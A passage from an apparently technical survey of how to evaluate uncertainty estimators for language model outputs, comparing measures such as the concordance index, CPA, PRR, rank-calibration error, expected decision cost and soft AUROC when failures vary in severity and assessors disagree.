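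The choice of cutoff for counting an answer as correct can reverse a ranking of real methods. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, scored GPT-3.5's answers to trivia questions by word overlap and varied the cutoff. Plain sequence probability ranked below the other methods when the cutoff was under 0.2 and above all of them when it was over 0.8. Word overlap mis-scores some answers, which may explain part of the reversal. On Meadow, a more open-ended benchmark, far more answers had mid-range scores, so the cutoff mattered even more.

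A cut does little harm if nearly all outputs lie at the two ends of the scale. It is also the right choice if the response to an error changes at the cut, for instance if a publisher corrects errors with a severity below 0.7 and withdraws the article for errors above it. Most published cuts have no such justification.

### Counting pairs

The concordance index avoids the cut by comparing every pair of outputs that differ in severity. It is the share of those pairs in which the more severe output has the higher uncertainty, with ties in uncertainty counting one half. The five outputs form ten such pairs. The estimator ranks two of them in the wrong order (Q and R, Q and S), so the index is 8/10 = 0.80.

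If severity has only two values, the concordance index is the same as AUROC. Kendall's rank correlation τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, which here is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. When there are no ties, the concordance index equals (τ + 1)/2.

The index depends only on the order of the severities, so it can be used when a panel can say which of two failures is worse but not by how much. For the same reason, misordering two failures with severities 0.2 and 0.4 lowers the index as much as misordering two with severities 0 and 1.

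*Computational Efficient Approximations of the Concordance Probability in a Big Data Setting* (Van Oirbeek, Ponnet and Verdonck, 2021) describes a variant that counts only pairs whose outcomes differ by more than a set gap, because telling nearly identical cases apart often has little practical use. With a gap of 0.25, eight of the ten pairs remain and the estimator ranks seven correctly, for a score of 0.88. With a gap of 0.5, only four pairs remain and it ranks all of them correctly. The variant therefore requires meaningful distances between severities, and it reintroduces an arbitrary threshold, which can raise the score from 0.80 to 1.00.

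### Averaging over every cut

Gneiting and Walz draw one ROC curve for every possible cut. They call the sequence a ROC movie because a computer can show the curves one after another as the cut rises. The five outputs give a movie of four frames, and the areas under these curves are the four AUROC values in the table above.

They then average the frames into a single curve, the universal ROC (UROC) curve. At each FPR, its height is a weighted average of the heights of all the frames. The weight of a cut is proportional to

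(number of outputs below the cut) × (number of outputs at or above it),

which is the number of pairs that the cut compares. For the five outputs these products are 4, 6, 6 and 4, so the weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The area under the averaged curve is the coefficient of predictive ability (CPA):

CPA = 0.2 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 0.67 + 0.3 × 0.83 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.85.

CPA is higher than the concordance index because it counts some pairs more than once. A pair enters one AUROC value for each cut that separates its two severities, so its weight is the number of steps between them, where a step leads from one severity value in the data to the next. The ten pairs have a total weight of 20. The estimator loses 1 for Q and R, which are one step apart, and 2 for Q and S, which are two steps apart. This leaves 17/20, which is again 0.85. Misordering a pair therefore lowers CPA more when its severities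 are more steps apart, which Gneiting and Walz consider closer to what matters in practice.

CPA is related to Spearman's rank correlation ρ in the same way as the concordance index is to Kendall's. When no two outputs have the same severity, CPA = (ρ + 1)/2. For the five outputs, ρ is 0.7. A perfect estimator always has a CPA of 1, but its ρ may be lower when severities are tied, as many are on a short scale. This is a reason to report CPA even though ρ is simpler.

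CPA also changes less than the concordance index when the outcome scale gets coarser. For normally distributed data in which score and outcome have a correlation of 0.8, CPA is 0.89 and the concordance index is 0.80 on the full continuous outcome. When the outcome is split in half, both equal the AUROC, which is 0.88. If their data behave roughly like this, teams using five-point and hundred-point scales could compare their CPA values with less worry.

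Like the concordance index, CPA uses only the ordering, so it would not change if R's severity were 0.21 instead of 0.4. This can be a strength, as Gneiting and Walz show with an example from weather forecasting. Temperatures in the tropics barely change from day to day, so every forecast there has a small error in degrees. The same forecasts do poorly on CPA because they are bad at distinguishing warmer days from cooler ones. Gneiting and Walz recommend reporting a rank-based measure alongside one that depends on size, and plotting AUROC against the cut if particular cuts are of interest. For the five outputs, the AUROC values at each cut (1.00, 0.67, 0.83, 1.00) are more informative than the CPA of 0.85.

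### A true-positive rate from the averaged curve

The UROC curve has the same axes as an ordinary ROC curve, but its height at 1% FPR is a weighted average of the frames' TPRs rather than a single TPR. With so few outputs, a 1% FPR allows no false alarms. The four frames then have TPRs of 1, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, and their weighted average is 0.65.

But the four heights are shares of different groups (four failures, then three, two and one), and the estimator did not flag 65% of any of them. What counts as a false alarm also changes between frames, since flagging S is a catch when the cut is at 0.7 but a false alarm when it is at 1.0.

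No threshold on the uncertainty score produces this number either. With the cut at 0.2, the user can flag four outputs without a false alarm, but at the other cuts the user can flag only T without one. A user who flags T alone gets TPRs of 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, which average 0.50. A user who flags all four outputs gets a TPR of 1 at every cut, but an average FPR of 0.50.

The averaged height can still help compare estimators near the left edge of the curve. For someone who has to use an estimator, it seems better to fix a single threshold, perhaps based on how many outputs reviewers can read, and report the share of failures caught at each level of severity.

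### Rejection curves

Language model researchers more often ask how good the remaining outputs are after the user discards the most uncertain ones. Lin and colleagues use the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the average accuracy of the remaining outputs against the share rejected, starting with the most uncertain. For LLaMA on trivia questions, keeping only the half that one of their measures of spread rated more certain raised accuracy from 62% to around 90%.

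They note that the curve works for any continuous outcome. In the experiment just mentioned, each question had a graded outcome, the share of its 20 sampled answers that were correct, but the 0.7 threshold had first determined whether each answer counted as correct.

The five outputs, P to T, have quality (1 minus severity) of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0. Their average quality is 0.54 when the user keeps all five and rises to 0.68 when the user rejects T. Rejecting Q next lowers the average to 0.63, because Q was a good output. Rejecting S raises it to 0.80, and rejecting R leaves only P, with a quality of 1.00. The area under the curve is the average of these five values, 0.73.

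This number is hard to interpret because it depends on how good the outputs were in the first place. Random rejection would give 0.54 here, and as Huang and colleagues point out, a model whose answers all have a quality above 0.9 will give any estimator a high area. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which Vashurin and colleagues use in their benchmark, corrects for this:

PRR = (area − area for random rejection) / (area for perfect rejection − area for random rejection).

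Perfect rejection of the five outputs gives an area of 0.783, so PRR = (0.730 − 0.540)/(0.783 − 0.540) = 0.78. A PRR of 1 means a perfect ordering, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. On a single set of outputs, PRR ranks estimators exactly as the area does, but its values are easier to compare across tasks.

Vashurin and colleagues grouped their results by output length, which is relevant because graded failures occur mostly in long texts. Sequence probability had a PRR of 0.71 for outputs of one or two characters but only 0.26 for outputs of more than 210. A measure of the spread in meaning between sampled answers had PRRs of 0.64 and 0.63 for the same two groups. The comparison used two models that are now old and small, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, and another language model supplied the quality scores. Still, a method's lead on very short answers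 did not predict its performance on long ones.

Both the area and PRR average the quality scores, so equal differences in score must represent equal differences in quality. For example, two outputs that each score 0.5 must together be as good as one perfect output and one worthless one.

### Rank-calibration

Huang and colleagues propose a different requirement, which is that outputs with higher uncertainty should have lower quality *on average*. If reg(u) is the average quality of outputs with uncertainty u, their rank-calibration error (RCE) is

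RCE = E | P(reg(U′) ≥ reg(U)) − P(U′ ≤ U) |,

where U and U′ are the scores of two independent random outputs. If an output is among the 10% least uncertain, its expected quality should also be in the top 10%. To estimate the error from data:

1. Sort the outputs by uncertainty and divide them into bins of equal size.
2. Work out the average uncertainty and the average quality in each bin.
3. For each bin, find the share of other bins with at least as high an average quality, and the share of other bins with no higher an average uncertainty.
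4. Take the absolute difference between the two shares and average it over the outputs.

A lower RCE is better, and an estimator unrelated to quality has an RCE of 0.5. Treating each of the five outputs as its own bin gives an RCE of 0.20, though five is far too few for real use.

The name comes from a link to ordinary calibration. When outcomes are binary and an estimator has an RCE of zero, a decreasing function can turn its scores into calibrated probabilities of a correct answer. But Huang and colleagues prove that an estimator can have almost any combination of RCE and ordinary calibration error.

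RCE needs no cutoff between good and bad answers, but it averages quality scores within each bin, so the distances between scores matter. After averaging, it uses only the order of the bins. The choice of quality scale can still have a large effect. For one graph-based estimator on Llama-2-chat's answers to reading comprehension questions, Huang and colleagues found an RCE of 0.065 when they scored quality by the similarity of text embeddings and 0.303 when they used METEOR, a word-matching score.

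### Expected decision cost

The measure closest to an actual decision puts failures and reviews in the same currency. Suppose an accepted output costs as much as its failure does damage (nothing, if it is good) and a rejected output costs a fixed amount γ, the price of sending it to a person. The expected decision cost is then

(total damage of accepted outputs + γ × number of rejected outputs) / number of outputs.

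*ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to a 1957 paper by Chow on character recognition. The idea requires more than the other measures do, because the differences between severities must be meaningful and we must know how to convert severity into the same units as the cost of a review.

Often nobody knows γ during development, so Estienne and colleagues average the cost over a range of values of γ. They treat the uncertainty score u as the expected damage of the output and assume that the user accepts the output whenever u is no greater than γ. Each γ has a weight proportional to γⁿ⁻¹, where n is a parameter. All values count equally when n = 1, and low values, where a review is a small burden compared with a failure, count most when n = 0. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences. With a large n, their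 metric approaches the plain error rate.

The formulas simplify if an answer is either right or wrong and u is a probability between 0 and 1. For n = 1, the loss is u² for a right answer and 1 + (1 − u)² for a wrong one. The average loss is the error rate plus the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between u and the outcome. For n = 0, the loss is u for a right answer and u − ln u for a wrong one, which grows without limit as u approaches zero.

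Because this metric treats the scores as probabilities, it detects miscalibration that rank-based measures do not. Estienne and colleagues checked the answers to 455 trivia questions by hand. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, sequence probability and stated confidence had almost the same area under the risk-coverage curve (a close relative of the accuracy-rejection curve, where lower is better), at 0.025 and 0.024. With n = 0, their costs differed much more, at 0.272 and 0.462, because the model was sometimes very confident in wrong answers. Estienne and colleagues consider it a major flaw that the area measures do not reflect this. It is a flaw only if someone will read the scores as probabilities, and they concede that their metric may not suit users who just tune a threshold on data.

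They also warn against comparing the AUROC of two systems that gave different answers. The labels then differ too, so the system with the higher AUROC may just have failed in ways that were easier to spot.

### One catastrophe and nine slips

Of 100 outputs, 90 are good, nine are slips and one is a catastrophe. One estimator, the slip-finder, gives the nine slips the highest scores but puts the catastrophe in the middle of the good outputs. The other, the catastrophe-finder, gives the catastrophe the highest score and spreads the slips evenly among the good outputs. The table shows both estimators' results on each measure when the catastrophe causes as much loss as two slips, and when it causes as much as 1,000. RCE uses ten bins. A review counts as half the loss of a slip, and each estimator's user has chosen the threshold that minimizes total loss.

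| Measure | Slip-finder (2 slips) | Catastrophe-finder (2 slips) | Slip-finder (1,000 slips) | Catastrophe-finder (1,000 slips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance index | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| CPA | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| PRR | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| RCE (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Total cost in slips (lower is better) | 6.5 | 9.5 | 27.5 | 9.5 |

The concordance index and CPA score the slip-finder higher however bad the catastrophe is, because they use only the order of the severities. CPA gives extra weight to wide gaps, but this doesn't help much. The cut that separates the catastrophe from everything else gets a weight of only about 10%, because it compares 99 pairs while the cut between good and bad outputs compares 900. At 1% FPR the slip-finder misses the catastrophe, yet its averaged curve has a height of 0.81. The problem is visible in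 the ROC movie's frame for the cut at the catastrophe, where the slip-finder has an AUROC of 0.45 and the catastrophe-finder has 1.00.

The estimator with the higher PRR changes once the catastrophe counts for about 11 slips. PRR can respond to the size of the damage because it averages damage, but this also means that a single output can change it a lot. If the slip-finder gave the catastrophe the lowest score instead of a middling one, its PRR on the two-slip scale would fall from 0.86 to 0.02, because every retained set, even the smallest, would include that output. This drop is partly fair, since the user would be trusting the worst output most, but the same sensitivity makes PRR very noisy when it is based on a handful of severe failures.

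RCE hardly reacts to the severity of the catastrophe, because making it 500 times worse can only move its bin to last place in the order of quality. Worse, a perfect estimator, which ranks all 90 good outputs below the slips and the slips below the catastrophe, gets an RCE of 0.40 here, a worse score than the slip-finder's. The definition requires average quality to fall strictly as uncertainty rises, and an estimator that gives different scores to equally good outputs violates this, even though the differences do no harm. RCE therefore depends on how well the model performs when most outputs are flawless, although Huang and colleagues present it as not directly tied to performance. Their description may be roughly true when quality varies continuously.

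Expected cost gives the most usable answer. Suppose each review counts as half a slip. If the catastrophe counts as two slips, the slip-finder's user reviews nine outputs, which counts as 4.5 slips, and accepts the catastrophe. If it counts as 1,000, that user has to review 55 outputs to reach the catastrophe. The catastrophe-finder's user reviews one output and accepts nine slips in both cases. Expected cost therefore favors the catastrophe-finder when the catastrophe counts as more than five slips. The threshold is 11 for PRR, which averages over rejection rates that neither user would choose. But the ranking still depends on one output, and a new sample of a hundred might contain no catastrophe.

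The averaged cost of Estienne and colleagues could in principle handle this case, because their formula allows any cost for a wrong answer. In their experiments, however, they assign every wrong answer the same cost, so the metric penalises confidently accepted errors equally, whether minor or catastrophic. Setting n = 0 increases the penalty for confident errors, but does so regardless of severity.

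When the formula uses real damages, the estimator has to predict expected damage instead of the probability of failure. Suppose one output certainly contains a slip, and another has a 1% chance of being a catastrophe as damaging as 1,000 slips and is otherwise fine. Their expected damages are 1 slip and 10 slips. If a review is worthwhile only when the expected damage exceeds 5 slips, the user should accept the first output and review the second. An estimator of the probability of failure scores them 100% and 1%, so any threshold that flags the second also flags the first. Estienne and colleagues point out more generally that an uncertainty score designed for one cost function can lead to poor decisions under another. Semantic entropy, P(True) and sequence probability don't estimate how much damage an error would do. A classifier trained on a model's activations could learn to predict damage,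 but its training data would have to include enough catastrophes.

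## Measures when competent assessors disagree about what failed

The marine biologists split three to two over the coral proposal, though none of them was mistaken about a fact. A researcher still has to convert such verdicts into labels to compute AUROC or the TPR at a low FPR.

Disagreements like this are common. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) measured how often language models disagree about the safety of samples from the BeaverTails dataset. Every pair gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the samples. The paper cites earlier evidence that people disagree more than models on such tasks, so the human figure is probably higher.

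### Four ways to combine verdicts

The usual method is majority vote, which labels an output a failure if more than half of its assessors fail it. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, object that majority vote treats an image that six of ten experts call positive the same as one that all ten call positive. Majority vote sets a threshold of 0.5 on the share of "fail" verdicts, and like a threshold on severity, this discards information, as *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall* (2023) points out. It is still the natural choice when the decision itself is made by majority, as on some grant panels.

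A stricter method keeps only the outputs on which all assessors agree and drops the rest.

The researcher can also compute the measure separately for each assessor, using only that person's verdicts as labels, and average the results. *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, by Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, examines why classifiers for toxic comments often have a high AUROC but are poorly received in practice. Their method, as Lionetti and colleagues describe it, first corrects for annotators who are inconsistent with themselves and then averages across annotators. Averaging per-assessor results requires each assessor to have judged many outputs and used both verdicts, which is rare when crowd workers split the labeling.

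Finally, the researcher can keep the soft label and adapt the measures to use it.

*Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) deals with cases where assessors disagree but a single true label exists, so it keeps the ordinary measures. When the outcome itself is contested, there is no true label for a majority vote to recover.

### Soft TPR, soft FPR and soft AUROC

Let output i have uncertainty score uᵢ, and let pᵢ be its soft label, the share of assessors who failed it. The output counts as a failure with weight pᵢ and as a non-failure with weight 1 − pᵢ. At a threshold t,

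soft TPR = (sum of pᵢ over outputs with uᵢ ≥ t) / (sum of pᵢ over all outputs),

soft FPR = (sum of 1 − pᵢ over outputs with uᵢ ≥ t) / (sum of 1 − pᵢ over all outputs).

Soft AUROC is the area under the curve of soft TPR against soft FPR, or

soft AUROC = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ (1 − pⱼ) [ 1(uᵢ > uⱼ) + ½ · 1(uᵢ = uⱼ) ] / (Σᵢ pᵢ · Σⱼ (1 − pⱼ)).

Lionetti and colleagues give essentially these definitions. If every pᵢ is 0 or 1, they reduce to the ordinary measures. If every output has the same number of verdicts, soft AUROC equals the ordinary AUROC computed on a list that includes each output once per verdict, labeled with that verdict. It is therefore the chance that an output drawn from the "fail" verdicts has a higher score than one drawn from the "pass" verdicts.

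Here, a soft label of 0.7 means that seven in ten assessors would judge the output a failure, and further investigation will not change it to a 1. *Soft Label PU Learning* (2024) also builds a TPR, an FPR and an AUC from soft labels, but its labels come from prior knowledge and express uncertainty about a true yes or no that exists for each item but has not been recorded.

Suppose 90% of assessors fail each output in the first half of a set, and 10% fail each output in the second half. An estimator scores every output in the first half higher than any in the second, but its order within each half is random.

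When the label is the majority verdict of a large panel, only the first half are failures. The estimator then has an AUROC of 1.00 and a TPR of 100% at 1% FPR.

With soft labels, the first half holds 90% of the total failure weight and 10% of the non-failure weight. The ROC curve therefore runs in straight lines from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.9) to (1, 1). The area under it is 0.90, and at a soft FPR of 1% the soft TPR is 9%. The odds formula for precision gives the same TPR. For any flagged output in the first half, the odds that a random assessor judges it a failure are 9 to 1. The base-rate odds are even, so the TPR is nine times the FPR.

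When the panel is small, the majority-vote figures depend heavily on its size. The table gives the expected results for the same estimator and outputs.

| Label | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor's verdict | 0.90 | 9% |
| Majority of three | 0.97 | 35% |
| Majority of five | 0.99 | 99% |
| Majority of a very large panel | 1.00 | 100% |
| Soft label, panel of any size | 0.90 | 9% |

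A team that hires five assessors will report a TPR eleven times as high as that of a team that hires one, even though its estimator is no better. The larger panel predicts the majority view of all assessors more reliably, but the user's next reviewer is one person, who will still disagree one time in ten.

Averaging over assessors also gives about 0.90 in this example if each assessor's dissents fall at random. The average differs from soft AUROC if the assessors differ only in how strict they are. Suppose an estimator ranks ten outputs from worst to best, and three assessors all agree with that order. One fails the worst two, another the worst five and the third the worst eight. The estimator has an AUROC of 1.00 for each assessor, for the majority vote and for the four outputs with unanimous verdicts, but its soft AUROC is 0.88. Each assessor could set a threshold that perfectly separates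 their own fails from their passes, but soft AUROC cannot show this because it compares one person's "fail" with another person's "pass". It therefore makes sense to report the per-assessor average alongside soft AUROC whenever the data allow.

### The ceiling

No estimator that sees only the output can beat 0.90 and 9% in the example with two halves. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis, in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, prove that ranking items by their probability of being positive gives a ROC curve at least as high, at every FPR, as any other ranking. When the label is the verdict of a randomly chosen assessor, that probability is p. Rearranging their formulas gives the best possible AUROC,

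ceiling = ½ + E|p − p′| / (4π(1 − π)),

where p and p′ are the shares for two outputs drawn at random and π is the average share. In the example, half of all pairs differ by 0.8 and the others do not differ, so E|p − p′| is 0.4 and the ceiling is 0.90. An estimator that also knew *who* would judge the output could do better, because it could learn that person's habits.

A low score can therefore come from disagreement among the assessors rather than a flaw in the estimator. Suppose that in another task, each output in one half gets a "fail" verdict from 70% of assessors, and each output in the other half from 30%. The ceiling is then 0.70 for AUROC and 2.3% for the TPR at 1% FPR. An estimator with an AUROC of 0.70 on this task has reached the ceiling, while one with 0.80 on the 90/10 task has covered only three quarters of the distance from chance to the ceiling. Comparing the two AUROCs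 without their ceilings would favor the wrong estimator.

As assessors disagree more, the ceiling on TPR at a low FPR falls much faster than the ceiling on AUROC. If half of all verdicts are "fail", reaching a TPR of 50% at 1% FPR requires the flagged outputs to get roughly 50 "fail" verdicts for every "pass". Few tasks with real disagreement contain many such outputs.

The formula overestimates the ceiling when each output has few verdicts, because chance splits in the panel look like real differences between outputs. With one verdict per output, every observed share is 0 or 1, so the formula gives 1.00 however much people disagree. With five verdicts per output in the 90/10 task, it gives 0.97, while the true ceiling is 0.90. A second method underestimates the ceiling. It ranks the outputs by four assessors' verdicts, scores that ranking against the fifth assessor's verdicts, and averages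 the scores over each choice of fifth assessor. In the same task, it gives slightly under 0.90. Reporting both estimates gives a range that contains the ceiling.

An estimator can score higher against an assessor's verdicts than another assessor would, so agreement between assessors is not the ceiling, although people often treat it as one. In the 90/10 task, two assessors agree on 82% of outputs, and one assessor's verdicts have an AUROC of 0.82 against another's. The estimator reaches 0.90 because it reflects what assessors in general think, while each assessor sometimes dissents from that view. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) makes this argument with simulations. In some of them, a model scores 67% where humans score 57%.

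Lionetti and colleagues trained simple classifiers on features from four image models and tested them on photographs of skin lesions and on chest X-rays. Soft scores were lower and closer together than ordinary ones, as we would expect from their lower ceilings. The order of the models also changed on several tasks, with an older network, VGG-16, often moving to the top. On one task, detecting a collapsed lung, the ordinary and soft AUROCs had a squared correlation of only 0.465, though this figure is rough because it rests on four models. The order can change because majority vote gives ten-out-of-ten and six-out-of-ten cases the same label, so the ordinary AUROC doesn't measure whether a model ranks the former above the latter. The soft measures gave more stable rankings when Lionetti and colleagues resampled the annotations.

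### When experts look no better than novices

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, study how disagreement among experts affects measured accuracy, treating an expert's verdict as a biased coin toss. If a share p_d of experts choose the majority label for a case, another expert with the same training chooses it with probability p_d. Over N such cases, that expert's expected accuracy against the majority label is p_d, with a standard error of √(p_d(1 − p_d)/N).

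An expert has a 99% chance of getting at least 80 of 100 cases right when p_d is 0.9, but only about a 1 in 60,000 chance when p_d is 0.6. On cases that split experts three to two, an expert's expected accuracy is 60%, only ten points higher than guessing between two labels. The results look even worse for rare conditions. If 1% of cases are positive and p_d is 0.9 throughout, only 8% of an expert's positive findings will match the majority.

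To test this, Elangovan and colleagues used 500 chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. Five radiologists had labeled the images, and three others had read them independently. The table shows the average accuracy of those three radiologists against the majority label, along with the accuracy of Gemini 3, a general-purpose model from Google.

| Split among the five | Expected accuracy | Enlarged heart: radiologists / model | Lung opacity: radiologists / model | Support devices: radiologists / model |
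|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 60% | 66% / 63% | 62% / 59% | 67% / 62% |
| 4 to 1 | 80% | 79% / 72% | 83% / 82% | 90% / 77% |
| Unanimous | close to 100% | 98% / 91% | 96% / 89% | 98% / 72% |

The coin-toss prediction is close in most cells. The model looks nearly as good as the five radiologists on the images that divided them, and clearly worse on those where they agreed. Comparisons between models have the same problem. Gemini 2.5 appeared better than Gemini 3 on the images that split the radiologists three to two, but worse on the unanimous ones.

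Their most striking example, an enlarged heart, is weaker than it looks. Over all images, the model and the radiologists have almost the same F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and TPR (0.66 and 0.68). On the unanimous images, the model scores 0.35 and the radiologists 0.70, but only six of those 162 images are positive, so a few findings determine both scores. The result for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, is much firmer because about 158 of its 345 unanimous images are positive.

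The paper's largest dataset also provides little support for the theory. It covers about 200,000 mammograms, each read by two doctors, with a third opinion where they disagreed. No independent doctor had read the images, so Elangovan and colleagues simulated one by drawing at random from the verdicts that had produced the label. The AI system's accuracy was 42 percentage points below the simulated doctor's on undisputed cases and 25 points below on disputed ones. However, the simulated doctor always scores 100% on undisputed cases, because every verdict it can draw matches the label.

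At one point they go further and claim that when p_d is 0.6, the expected accuracy of any classifier is 60%. This is true of a classifier that votes the way a random expert does. A model that always predicts the more popular verdict can do better. In the 90/10 task, it would match a large panel's majority every time, while each assessor would match that majority 90% of the time.

They also argue that soft labels do not escape the problem. This is right for rankings, because if assessors split evenly on every output, every estimator has a soft AUROC of 0.5. But soft AUROC at least has a maximum achievable value, which would also be 0.5 here and would show that the data could not distinguish the estimators on this measure. Some other measures can still distinguish them. For example, the average squared error against individual verdicts is 0.25 for an estimator that predicts a 50% chance of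 a "fail" and 0.41 for one that predicts 90%.

### Dropping the disputed outputs

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, with the number of cases and the share of positives at each level. In their X-ray data, a majority of the five radiologists found an enlarged heart in 151 of the 500 images, but all five found one in only six. Reporting only the unanimous images would keep the most reliable labels, but it would discard 145 of the 151 positive cases and lower the share of positives from 30% to 4%.

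Testing an estimator only on outputs that assessors agree about leaves the cases where a user least needs it. If every competent reader would fail an output, the user can probably see the problem too. Models tend to be least reliable on disputed cases, at least as measured by agreement with people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with human coders of texts and found that the models' agreement with a held-out coder fell sharply on texts that had divided the other coders. An estimator that separated the obvious cases perfectly but ordered the disputed ones at random would still get an AUROC of 1.00 on a test limited to unanimous outputs.

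Whether a panel is unanimous about an output also depends on the panel's size and on chance. In the 90/10 task every output is equally disputed, but a panel of five will be unanimous on 59% of them by chance, and a panel of ten on only 35%. Collecting more verdicts per output therefore shrinks the test set if it includes only unanimous cases. The unanimous subset is useful for checking whether an estimator catches obvious failures, provided that the results for the other outputs appear next to it.

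### Do uncertainty scores follow the spread of human verdicts?

Several recent studies test whether models are more uncertain where people disagree more. The evidence that they are is fairly good for short classification tasks. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, language models disagreed with one another far more on texts the human coders disagreed on. The paper attributes much of this disagreement to ambiguity in the texts or the coding instructions. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if the disputed texts were harder and the models made more mistakes on them.

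*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) looks at the probabilities a single model assigns to the possible labels. For two of the models, human agreement on BABE, a media bias dataset, rose as these probabilities became more concentrated. For a third, Qwen3-32B, the relationship was weaker and agreement did not rise steadily. Emotion labels seem harder. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) states its main finding in its title and cites earlier work in which language models generally struggled to predict disagreement.

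Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of uncertainty scores in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*. They tested 30 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and measured human uncertainty by the entropy of people's answers to each question. The correlations between the models' scores and human entropy were mostly weak to moderate on multiple-choice general knowledge, inconsistent on reading comprehension, and very weak, though consistently significant, on survey questions about opinions. When the models answered the general-knowledge questions in their own words and their scores were compared with people's response times, there was almost no correlation. Instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow requests) matched people less well than their untuned versions.

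These results are weaker evidence about contested outcomes than the correlations suggest. When older adults give four different answers to a general-knowledge question, most of the spread comes from people who don't know the answer. Only the opinion questions involve disagreement without ignorance, and the correlation for those was very weak. The study also concerns answers to questions rather than verdicts on a model's output, and answers may vary just because several are right.

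A model may contain some information about human disagreement that its output probabilities don't reflect. Moore and colleagues fitted linear regressions to the activations of Gemma 2 9B and predicted human entropy with a correlation of about 0.6, compared with at most 0.32 for scores based on the output probabilities. The comparison is uneven because only the regressions were trained on human data.

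A high correlation with human disagreement does not show that a model favors the same verdict as people. *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) found that many entropy-based scores followed human disagreement even though the models did not rank the answers in the order people preferred. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) therefore uses two measures. One correlates the model's variance with the human variance, p(1 − p), and the other compares the predicted share of people choosing each verdict with the real share. A model that predicts 10% wherever the true share is 90%, and 90% wherever it is 10%, matches the human variance exactly but gets every share wrong by 80 percentage points.

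The same problem affects anyone who wants to flag failures. Human variance is greatest when assessors split evenly and zero when they all agree, including when they all fail the output. Suppose there are three groups of outputs of equal size, and all assessors fail the outputs in the first group, half fail those in the second, and none fail those in the third. An estimator that ranks outputs perfectly by human variance puts the second group first and ties the other two. Its soft AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance, while the best possible score is 0.94.

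### What the estimator should predict

*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) examines what it means when a model spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. All of them may be plausible, or the prediction may be untrustworthy. No one can tell which without first deciding what the probabilities are supposed to predict, and there are at least three candidates.

The estimator could predict the verdict of one assessor. The person who relies on an output is often a single editor or physician with settled habits, who has little use for what colleagues would have said. In the example of three assessors who differ in strictness, this target allows a perfect score for each of them, while soft labels allow at most 0.88. However, the estimator then needs a record of that person's past verdicts. It also learns to predict what the person will accept, including their quirks, which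 is hard to defend when the output affects other people. If the chosen assessor is an official adjudicator, the verdict may look more authoritative than it is. Elangovan and colleagues argue that an adjudicator's label is just another expert's opinion, since a different adjudicator might have decided otherwise.

Predicting the share of "fail" verdicts uses all the data, and the predictions can be checked. Among outputs with a predicted share of 0.3, about 30% of new verdicts should be failures. Testing such an estimator against majority labels would be a mistake, because correct predictions can look underconfident. In the 90/10 task, predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 match the probability that the next assessor says "fail", but under majority labels, 100% of the outputs in the first group fail and 0% in the second. Liu and colleagues mention this difficulty with calibration when people disagree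 about the label.

But a share depends on who is on the panel, and a panel of chemists might split differently on the coral proposal from a panel of marine biologists. It also depends on how assessors answer when they can see both sides. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the verdicts assessors consider reasonable from the one they pick when a form allows only one. Suppose all assessors think that either verdict on an output is defensible. The soft label is 1 if they all resolve the doubt by failing the output and 0 if they all resolve it by passing, even though their opinions are the same in both cases. Letting assessors mark every verdict they find reasonable fixes this.

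Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial language models as judges of toxic comments. The model chosen with the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one chosen with a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings.

The remaining candidate is quality by a stated standard, for example "the proposal fails if no possible result of the experiment would count against its hypothesis". Two assessors who disagree about whether a proposal is good may well agree about whether it fails this standard. A stated standard also lets an author contest a verdict by pointing to the text, and it keeps its meaning when the panel changes. If *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* is right that ambiguous instructions cause some of the disagreement, better standards would reduce it and so raise the ceiling.

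Somebody has to write the standard, and the dispute may just move there. The biologists reviewing the coral proposal disagreed about whether the answer would be important, and a rule that settled this would only record one side's opinion. Leaving importance out of the standard would restore agreement, but the estimator would then give a low uncertainty score to a sound but pointless experiment. For a proposal like this one, it seems better to report both the chance that the design fails the written standard and the share of reviewers who would call the question unimportant, and to test each number against its own labels.

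## What wrong labels do to the measures

The three readers who passed the flawed proof were wrong about a fact, unlike the biologists who disagreed over the coral proposal. A test that relies on the readers' labels counts the proof as a good output, so if an estimator gives it a high uncertainty score, the test records a false alarm. From here on, we assume that each output either failed or did not, and that the assessor sometimes gets this wrong. How much these errors distort the measures depends mainly on whether they are related to the uncertainty scores.

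### Errors unrelated to the score

Let a be the share of non-failures among outputs labeled as failures, and b the share of failures among outputs labeled as non-failures. These shares differ from the assessor's error rates. If failures are rare, a can be 50% even when the assessor wrongly labels only 5% of non-failures as failures.

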